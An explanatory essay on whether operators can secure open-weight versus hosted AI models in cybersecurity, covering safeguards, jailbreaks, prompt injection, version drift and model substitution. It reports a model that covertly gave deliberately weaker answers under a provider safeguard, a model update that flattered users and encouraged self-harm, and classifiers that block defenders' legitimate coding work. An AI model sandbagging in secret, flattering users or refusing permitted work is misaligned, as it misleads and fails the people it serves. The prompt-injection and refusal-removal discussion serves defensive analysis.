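# Open-weight and API-only AI models in cybersecurity: can operators secure what they cannot inspect?

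## What does an operator control in an open-weight model and in a hosted one?

Cybersecurity teams use large AI models to sort alerts, search source code for flaws and write up incidents. An organisation can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, on its own machines. It can also send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which outsiders can reach only through a company's apps or programming interface. The company that runs a hosted model and decides who may use it is the provider.

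The choice between an open-weight and a hosted model matters to operators and defenders, and many organisations are both. An operator, such as a bank that lets a model handle customer email, builds on or uses a model and is responsible for the security of the resulting system. A defender is anyone who protects computer systems from attack, including incident responders and vulnerability researchers. Some people argue that neither can secure, or rely on, a model that they cannot inspect, test or run locally. Others reply that nobody can monitor a model's use, repair it everywhere or withdraw it unless somebody runs it centrally. Much of this disagreement is about who can do what to which model, which depends on a few technical facts.

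### Weights, inference and APIs

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for a particular input. The developer sets them by training, which means running the model on vast numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research on advanced AI. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing because they are only a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

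Inference means using a model's weights to compute an output from an input. An operator can run inference for an open-weight model on a server in its own building. With a hosted model, the operator's software sends text to the provider through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which programs exchange requests and data. The provider's machines do the computing and send back only the result.

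The result a hosted service returns is rarely produced by the model alone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what a provider may add: hidden instructions placed before the user's text, filters on the output, web search, and personalisation from earlier conversations. An outsider who gets a strange answer cannot tell which part of the system produced it. The paper defines an open-weight release as one that includes the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model processes), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Its user can run the model without the provider's additions and see the probability it assigns to every possible next unit of text, whereas a user of a closed chat product sees only the finished answer.

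### From fully closed to fully open

People often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also receive the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most "open" releases fall well short. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and include inference code but no training code.

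The missing data matters for security because an operator that has only the weights cannot search the training data for material that an attacker planted. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the operator also cannot rebuild the model from scratch to check the developer's account. They also doubt that licences restrain anyone who means harm, because Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its terms prohibited military use.

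Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of release, with examples that are now at least one model generation old. At the first level, only the developer can use the model (Google's Flamingo). At the second, outsiders can use it only in a particular application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. At the third, other software can call the model through an API, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, training it further on their own examples without holding the weights, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. At the fifth, users can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, either with restrictions on use (BLOOM, from the research project BigScience) or with none.

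A provider can close an API but cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are public. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it and pass it on. A thief could also steal and release a hosted model's weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

An operator can use an open-weight model without running its own servers. A third party, typically a cloud company, can download the weights and sell access to the model through its own API. Day-to-day use is then much like use of a hosted model, because the operator sends its requests to another company, which keeps the service running. But the operator can also switch to a rival host or download the weights itself. The same model may behave a little differently after the move. Michaelov and colleagues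 warn that hardware, software versions and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save computing) can all affect behaviour, so an operator that has tested a model on its own machines has reason to test the rented version again.

### Three security problems

The word "security" covers three jobs in this debate, and different people can do each of them.

One job is to protect a system built on a model, for example by preventing strangers from tricking the bank's email assistant into leaking customer records. The operator has most of the means to do this with either an open-weight or a hosted model, because it decides which records the assistant can read and which actions need a human's approval. The model's developer can help by making the model harder to trick.

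Using a model to protect other systems has different requirements. When an incident responder asks a model what a suspicious program does, the model has to be good enough to work it out, and it has to answer. The provider of a hosted model has some control over whether it answers, but no outside company does if the responder runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

Criminals or hostile states may also misuse a model to attack others. The provider of a hosted model can refuse their requests, monitor their use and block their access. The developer of an open-weight model has to act before release, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, though platforms can later remove copies modified for harm. Operators can do almost nothing about how strangers use a model, but they can make their own systems harder to attack.

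*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the field in nearly the same way, under the keywords Secure, Defend and Thwart. Thwart matches only loosely, because it covers an organisation's own resilience to AI-enabled attacks and not a provider's power to close an attacker's account. That omission is reasonable in guidance for ordinary organisations, but account closure is the power that supporters of hosting value most.

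People often use evidence about one of these jobs to argue about another. If researchers get a hosted model to write attack code, they have found a weakness in the provider's protection against misuse, but the bank's email assistant may be just as safe as before. Similarly, banning a ransomware gang from the provider's service doesn't stop that assistant from leaking records. The jobs can also conflict, since a block meant for criminals may stop a defender who needs to ask the same question.

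### Access, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The customer of a hosted model has black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but not its weights or internal computations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, which means they can examine and alter both the weights and the computations. One bad answer in a black-box test is enough to prove that a fault exists, but finding no bad answers is much weaker evidence that the model has no faults.

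A provider can grant white-box access to a model without releasing it publicly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine model internals and other confidential material under secure conditions and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They consider assessments of public information and public products valuable but insufficient. The operator still could not inspect the model, but it would have an auditor's conclusions as well as the provider's claims.

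White-box access also gives less insight than the name suggests, because the file an operator can open contains billions of numbers. Researchers have methods for interpreting a model's internal computations, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described them as uncommon and not known to compete with other ways of evaluating models. The more certain benefits are that the operator can retrain the model, read its output probabilities and run the same test on the same version a year later.

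Attackers also differ in their access. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows and can do. Someone who learns that a company's assistant runs on a particular open-weight model can study a copy of that model in private for as long as they like.

Two kinds of attack recur throughout the debate: jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user works against the provider by wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour instead of one narrow task. In prompt injection, an outsider works against the operator by hiding instructions in material that the model will read. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists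 documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as places that may contain such instructions. For example, the bank's assistant might open an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions meant for it.

Jailbreaks are mostly unnecessary for a user who has downloaded the weights, because that user can train the refusals away and no provider is watching. Prompt injection remains a problem, because a hostile email can reach an assistant on the bank's own server as easily as one on a provider's. Developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, which Bengio and colleagues collected, show that injection succeeded less often over time but still at a relatively high rate when the attacker had ten attempts.

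### Safeguards on a hosted model

A provider usually relies on several layers of safeguards, in case one fails:

- Refusal training: the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests.
- Safety classifiers: separate automated systems flag or block risky requests and answers (and, if the provider sets them strictly, many legitimate ones, known as false positives).
- Account monitoring: the provider logs use and looks for suspicious patterns.
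- Bans: the provider closes the accounts of people who break its rules.
- Withdrawal: the provider switches the model off for everyone.

Of these, only refusal training is part of the weights. The rest run on the provider's machines or depend on its staff, so they do not come with a download. An operator of an open-weight model can add classifiers and logs, but it must choose, install and maintain them itself, and they cover only its own users.

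People can also deliberately remove a model's refusal training by fine-tuning it, with little cost or effort. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident, through small and apparently harmless changes that standard evaluations often failed to flag. A security team that fine-tunes a model on its own incident reports therefore has to retest the model's safeguards.

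### Who can do what

The table sets out who holds each kind of control in the three arrangements that an operator is most likely to choose between.

| Control | Hosted model, through the provider's API | Open-weight model, through a third party's API | Open-weight model, on the operator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the weights | The provider, and any auditor it admits | Anyone, on a downloaded copy | The operator, and anyone else with a copy |
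| Test | The operator, with black-box access | The operator: black-box on the service, white-box on a downloaded copy | The operator, with white-box access |
| Log use | The provider, for all customers; the operator, for its own requests | The third party, for its customers; the operator, for its own requests | The operator |
| Fix the version | The provider; the operator can choose only among versions on offer | The third party; the operator can leave and keep its own copy | The operator |
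| Patch | The provider, for everyone at once | The third party, for its own service | The operator; the developer can publish a fix but cannot install it |
| Revoke access | The provider, for one account or for all | The third party, for its own service only | Nobody outside the operator |
| Keep data in-house | Nobody: requests go to the provider | Nobody: requests go to the third party | The operator |

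A fully open release would change two rows, because the operator could inspect the training data as well as the weights and, with enough money, retrain the model to patch a fault. Where a provider offers API fine-tuning, the operator of a hosted model can do a small part of the patching.

Control over the version matters because every test result is about one version. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison in which performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 versions it used are no longer available, so nobody can repeat it. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users name an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives assurances of both. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within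 days or weeks, because the provider can change the model or the software around it.

Hosted models are easier to patch than open-weight ones. The provider can correct a hosted model for every customer at once, including those who don't know about the fault. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and rely on others to install it. Until they do, companies that have built the old version into their products inherit its flaws. An operator that values having a version that doesn't change also keeps that version's faults until it acts.

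Open-weight and hosted models differ most in whether the provider can revoke access. A provider can cut off users of a hosted model by closing their accounts, retiring the model or switching it off during an emergency. It cannot do this to an operator that has its own copy of the weights, or to an attacker that has one.

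## What do supporters and critics of open weights claim about defence?

Supporters and critics of open weights agree that nobody can revoke a downloaded model. Supporters value this because defenders cannot lose the tool in the middle of an attack, while critics object that attackers cannot lose it either. The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American research.

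### The case for openness

The hosting platform Hugging Face published *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) just after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could rapidly find and patch software flaws. It attributes this ability to a whole system, including computing power, training data and the software around the model. It concludes that others can build something comparable and that attackers will be among them. It argues that defenders therefore need the same class of capability, and that open models prevent it from being limited to a few rich organisations.

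The company also argues that defence has become a race to find a flaw, confirm it, coordinate a response and distribute the patch. Many people can share this work on an open project, while only the vendor can see and fix closed code. AI can also help people work out what a program does without its source code, so keeping code closed hides less than it used to. The company adds that an organisation with sensitive data can inspect an open system, fine-tune it on its own records and run it behind its own firewall.

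Much of the case for open weights is really about open code and tools. For example, volunteers can repair an open-source program with help from a hosted model. Hugging Face also argues that a person who approves an AI agent's actions must be able to see what it did and why. But readable logs and open software around the model can provide much of that, whichever model the agent uses. Of the benefits supporters claim, running and adapting a model in private most clearly requires the weights.

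On 24 July, companies put a broader case to US policymakers in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft led the effort, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatory companies at the launch, and by 3 August Microsoft's page listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, are also listed, but Anthropic is not.

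Most of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership. Its argument about defence has roughly this form:

1. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
2. Open models spread that capability, and they let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities.
3. Closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may be unable to detect their failures.
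4. Reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.
5. Policymakers should therefore not prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also don't ask for every model to be open. But they don't estimate how much attackers gain from the same release. Premise 1 is about capability, which a hosted model can also supply, and premise 3 shows only that closed models have risks of their own.

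### The critics' reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. His greatest worry was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, a danger that does not depend on whether the weights are published.

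Amodei's second worry does concern openness, because developers can do little to safeguard, monitor or withdraw a model once they have released its weights. He denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The signatories had made a slightly weaker claim than the one he denied, writing that AI safety "may" depend on openness. He concluded that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, with the results used to judge whether open models pose more risk.

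The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, makes the same point about control in its newsletter piece *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, and goes further. It acknowledges that open models can help defenders too, but holds that "the offense-defense balance generally favors attackers".

Both critics illustrate this with biology. A capable model might help someone release a deadly pathogen quickly, while a vaccine would take far longer to develop and distribute, even with AI's help. The example doesn't carry over directly to cybersecurity, where a software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. It still matters when deciding whether to release a model, because the same weights contain whatever the model has learned about either subject. A developer could try to filter the biology out of the training data. Casper, O'Brien and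 colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering has significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some experiments, though one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Positions that cross the camps

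Commercial interest explains some of these positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to closed models. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But OpenAI signed the letter, so commercial interest doesn't always predict a company's position, and it can't establish whether an argument is sound.

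Several people with experience of defending systems hold views that fit neither label. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, calls for wide access to powerful hosted models and for more open releases by American companies. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that what matters is who adopts new capabilities and how fast. In Saxe's view, defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them, and says they can already modify open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Saxe therefore wants providers to offer their best cybersecurity capabilities widely, while monitoring use and responding rapidly to abuse.

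Saxe's case for open releases, unlike Hugging Face's, rests on the danger that companies in democracies will come to let Chinese models, under the indirect control of the Chinese state, execute commands on their servers. Saxe concedes that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capability "in the shadows", but considers this the smaller risk and gives no figures to support that judgement. Saxe also argues that attackers have had AI for phishing and impersonation for years without transforming their operations. Later that month the security company Sysdig announced what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). One case is not the crisis that Saxe says restrictionists predicted, but it weakens an argument that relies on attackers' operations not having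 changed.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, wants defenders to have broad access to the best hosted models, which would not require anyone to publish weights. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects to safeguards that block ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris argues that attackers already have open-weight and foreign models, and that a bug remains in the software whether or not a particular model will help find it. Moussouris compares the safeguards to the US government's treatment of strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s. As a result of that policy, browsers and web services shipped with weak ciphers, which attackers exploited. Moussouris would keep some safeguards and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

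Özcan and colleagues also reject a choice between open and closed models. They propose a tiered approach in which developers release a model's weights only if the model meets concrete, testable safety criteria.

### Two arguments that people run together

Supporters of open weights often argue both that defenders need models they can run themselves and that keeping weights closed achieves little because safeguards on hosted models can be bypassed anyway. These two arguments need different evidence. Both appear in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founding statement of a group of companies that promotes open tools for security. The statement cites hosted models' refusal to help Hugging Face analyse an intrusion in July 2026, and concludes that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own machines may be unable to respond when speed matters most. It adds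 that closed weights do not stop determined attackers from seeking or exploiting powerful AI.

Supporters first argue that open weights are more reliable for defenders, because a provider may refuse a defender's request, some evidence is too sensitive to send outside the organisation, and an emergency leaves no time to negotiate. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." If these premises hold, a defender should keep a capable local model ready. It doesn't follow that developers should publish the weights of their strongest models, because the local model only has to be good enough for the job. A provider could also reduce the problem by blocking vetted defenders less often. Hugging Face drew a limited conclusion from the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to prepare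 a local model in advance and adds that the experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The second argument is right that people get past the safeguards on hosted models. This reduces the benefit of keeping weights closed, but it doesn't show that release would be equally safe. If 100 criminals ask a hosted model for help with an attack and its safeguards fail against 40 of them, the provider has still stopped 60, and publishing the weights would help those 60 too. The 40 are also worse off than they would be with a copy of the weights, because the provider may notice them, close their accounts or repair the weakness they used. Keeping weights closed would have no value against misuse only if the safeguards stopped nobody and the monitoring caught nobody.

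Saxe's point about existing open models complicates this calculation. If 50 of the 60 blocked criminals switch to an open-weight model that can do the same job, keeping the model closed has prevented only ten attacks. The benefit therefore depends on how well the safeguards work and how far open models lag behind.

The "leaks anyway" argument also leaves out a connection between the two kinds of model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to identify vulnerabilities in similar closed models that would be harder to find by working on the closed models alone. Some of the leaks in hosted models may therefore result from the release of other models' weights.

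### Kerckhoffs's principle

The signatories of the July letter appeal to the history of software, where openness has often improved security. The idea goes back to at least 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key should be secret, because it is a short piece of information that users can change if the enemy learns it, which is easier than replacing every cipher machine in an army. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the assumption more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

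Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to remain secure if its design gets out, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the design. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a well-built system may make an attacker's work harder, but argue that relying on that secrecy is a mistake because it creates false confidence and, over time, tends to produce weaker designs. When Kerckhoffs wrote, a system's design and its implementation were nearly the same thing. *Increased security through open source* (2008) points out that modern designs are complex and hard to implement correctly, so accepting the principle for a published design leaves open whether it also covers the source code.

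*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), a paper on using AI to analyse ciphers, extends Kerckhoffs's principle much further, concluding that AI for such analysis should be open public infrastructure. The paper also has a practical reason for using open models, because commercial platforms frequently mistakenly flag legitimate research and interrupt it. That reason does not depend on Kerckhoffs's principle, which does not cover who should own or run the tools.

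The principle is useful for designing AI systems. A bank's email assistant should stay safe even if outsiders learn which model it uses or what hidden instructions it has. Likewise, a provider's safeguards should hold up against people who understand how they work. Both recommendations apply whether the weights are open or closed.

Publishing a model's weights, however, reveals more than its design. Someone who knows how a cipher works still cannot read the messages without the key, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can use everything the model can do, including whatever the developer built safeguards to withhold in order to prevent misuse.

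### Anderson's equivalence result

Even for ordinary software, openness does not automatically favour the defender, because anyone who can read the source code can look for flaws, whether to fix or exploit them. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson challenged supporters of both open and closed systems. He argued that, under certain assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally. He later explained the result and its limits in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

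The result builds on a model of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Testers find obvious bugs within minutes, while others may take years to appear. The chance that any one bug escapes notice falls exponentially with testing, but a large program contains bugs with many different rates of discovery, and those that remain are the ones that are hard to find. The chance of hitting a new flaw in the program therefore falls much more slowly, halving only when testing time doubles. It is roughly K/t, where t is the time spent testing and K reflects the initial quality of the code.

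Now suppose that closing the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the defenders have already tested with the code and only the attackers have to work without it, the attackers' chance falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders also had to test without the code, their t hours of testing were equivalent to only t/λ hours with it. The two effects then cancel, and the attackers' chance is K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t again.

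For example, suppose K is 1 and the defenders test for 10,000 hours. With open code, an attacker has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new flaw in the next hour. If closing the code makes flaws five times harder to find for the attacker alone, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000. If it makes them five times harder to find for the defenders too, their testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours with open code. They leave more of the easier flaws in place, so the attacker's chance returns to 1 in 10,000.

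Anderson's proof assumes that there are many independent bugs, and that people find them at random and fix each one immediately. Real systems differ on all of these points, and Anderson wanted to draw attention to those differences. Open projects may attract more careful programmers, which lowers K, or users who report faults better, which makes testing more effective. But customers often delay installing patches, and IBM once fixed mainframe bugs only after customers had reported them eight times.

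A large number of rare bugs favours the attacker whether the code is open or closed. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of use on average to appear. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find only about one bug in a thousand, and so will probably miss the one the attacker uses.

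### What breaks the tie for model weights

Researchers borrowed ideas from software security to argue about models long before the July letter. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, calling this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics replied that secrecy was ineffective and that defenders needed the model to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that both sides had borrowed conclusions that depended on particular features of software. Software patches are often easy to make, fully remove the flaw and reach users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less.

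Model weights are harder to read than source code. A programmer who finds a mistake in source code can usually point to the line and change it, but nobody can yet do this reliably with a model's weights. Defenders still gain something from having the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the best available. But an attacker can use a model without understanding it, so the difficulty of reading weights hinders people looking for faults more than people exploiting the model's abilities.

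Secondly, nobody can recall the copies, so Anderson's assumption that people fix flaws as soon as they find them does not hold. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

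The irreversibility argument is strongest as a concern about misuse, because criminals who find a model helpful will keep the old version after a corrected one is released. It is a much weaker objection to an operator securing its own system with open weights, because the operator suffers from the fault and has reason to replace the model. A bank whose model is too easily fooled by hostile emails, for example, wants the corrected version and can install it like a software patch.

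The third difference is that anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, people have done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Developers of tamper-resistant models can only hope to make removal laborious. Open-source software has no close equivalent, since its security doesn't usually depend on stopping the person who runs it from using one of its functions.

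These differences suggest that publishing weights favours attackers more than publishing source code does. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion but calls it tentative, because many factors affect the balance. This comparison with software does not establish whether attackers or defenders gain more overall from a particular model.

Anderson's reasoning also applies to models used to find flaws in other software. A model that finds bugs quickly lowers λ for everyone who uses it. If software makers adopt it as fast as attackers do and install every fix, the gains may cancel out in the long run. Until then, attackers may benefit from old, unmaintained programs and from patches that customers haven't installed. Saxe's claim that defenders have more people, more computing power and control over the software implies that this period will be short or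 that defenders will gain more than attackers. Amodei wants tests to settle the matter, but pre-release tests of a model's abilities cannot measure how quickly thousands of companies will patch their systems.

A provider can give defenders a head start on attackers by opening a hosted model to defenders first. If a developer instead publishes the weights immediately, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers offer partial access first, watch for unexpected uses and then decide whether to release the weights.

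Supporters of release also argue that attackers will soon get an equally good model from somebody else, so holding one back achieves nothing. Saxe makes a version of this argument, reasoning that the United States and China are unlikely to cooperate well enough to stop capabilities from spreading. Shevlane and Dafoe reject it as a basis for a single developer's decision, because every developer could use the same excuse. They think each developer should ask what decision it would want the whole field to adopt. This rule works well for developers who might coordinate, but it gives less guidance to one whose competitors will publish regardless.

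Because releasing a model's weights is irreversible, a developer that does have a choice has reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about the margin of safety and notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

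## Can an operator secure a hosted model it cannot inspect?

Most operators have no say in whether a developer publishes its model's weights. A bank that wants one of the strongest models for its email assistant will usually have to use a hosted one, which it cannot inspect. The bank can still do a lot to secure the assistant, though more by limiting what the model can do than by studying it.

### What the provider does not show

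The provider may place hidden instructions ahead of the ones the bank writes for its assistant, and small differences in a prompt can change a model's answers considerably. According to Michaelov and colleagues, Claude is one of the few chat products whose provider publishes any of these hidden instructions. Providers also rarely disclose how their software picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. The major APIs don't offer fully repeatable output either, so the same email may get a different reply tomorrow even if nothing has changed.

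The model that answers may not be the one the bank chose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model, and building frontier AI. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a request that triggers a classifier in the company's apps goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user gets a notice. Through the main API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. The operator can write its own fallback or switch on an automatic one, in which case the response records the change of model.

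A bank using the API can therefore tell which model answered, provided its software reads and stores that record. The two models differ in how well they resist prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8. Both models used extended reasoning and had no extra protection against injection. If the bank tests its agent only on Fable 5 and then turns on automatic fallback, some requests will go to a model the bank hasn't tested, which may be much more vulnerable to these attacks.

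Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, under one of its safeguards at launch, the model deliberately gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Critics, including AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, called this "secret sabotage".

Anthropic's account confirms the report but makes the problem look narrower. The company disclosed the policy in the 319-page system card published with the model, but didn't tell users when the policy affected them. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. In it, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard targeted tasks such as building the infrastructure for training large models, so it would almost certainly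 never have affected a bank's email assistant.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one could be narrower, ship sooner and block few legitimate requests. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off, apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The system card's list of corrections records the change on 11 June.

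The episode shows that a provider can weaken selected answers. Customers found out because Anthropic had written it down, not because they had noticed worse answers. The episode is not evidence that providers secretly weaken security work.

The bank also cannot see how the provider stores its data. It has to rely on the contract for how long the provider keeps emails, which country it keeps them in, who may read them and whether it uses them for training. Providers keep some of this material to look for misuse. A court can also override a deletion policy, as happened in May 2025, when a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of many API customers. The obligation lasted until September. The bank's most dependable protection is to send less information, for example by replacing names and account numbers with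 placeholders before a request leaves its own systems.

### Silent changes and substituted models

A provider can change a hosted service after a customer has tested it. Fable 5 returned from a suspension on 1 July with a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic announced this change, but providers don't announce every change.

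Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheap way to look for unannounced changes to hosted models, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model). They asked for one token of output (a word or part of a word) and the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because of other traffic on the server, so the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24 and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's normal variation.

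The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models that companies were serving through APIs. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, although the sample's average rate would have produced about six. An operator that rents an open-weight model from a third party therefore doesn't get the fixed version it would have on its own machines. When the researchers asked companies about earlier suspected changes, two never replied and two others declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

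The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and the researchers had no independent record of what had changed. It also works only where the API returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

A later method needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin a model's answer. If someone sends such a prompt repeatedly at the least random setting, an unchanged model keeps producing both words, but even a slight change to its weights usually makes it favour one. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter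 Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year on average.

Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the change either. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had the weights, but inspecting them would not have revealed a fault in the servers.

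The clearest evidence of outright model substitution comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which claim to sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official provider doesn't operate. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to specially chosen questions with the known patterns of particular models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed this test. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API but about 37% through the resellers.

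A fingerprint that matches a different model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. An endpoint that passes today may serve another model next week. These results don't suggest that official providers swap models. The bank can avoid most of this risk by buying from the official provider or from a reseller that documents where it sends requests.

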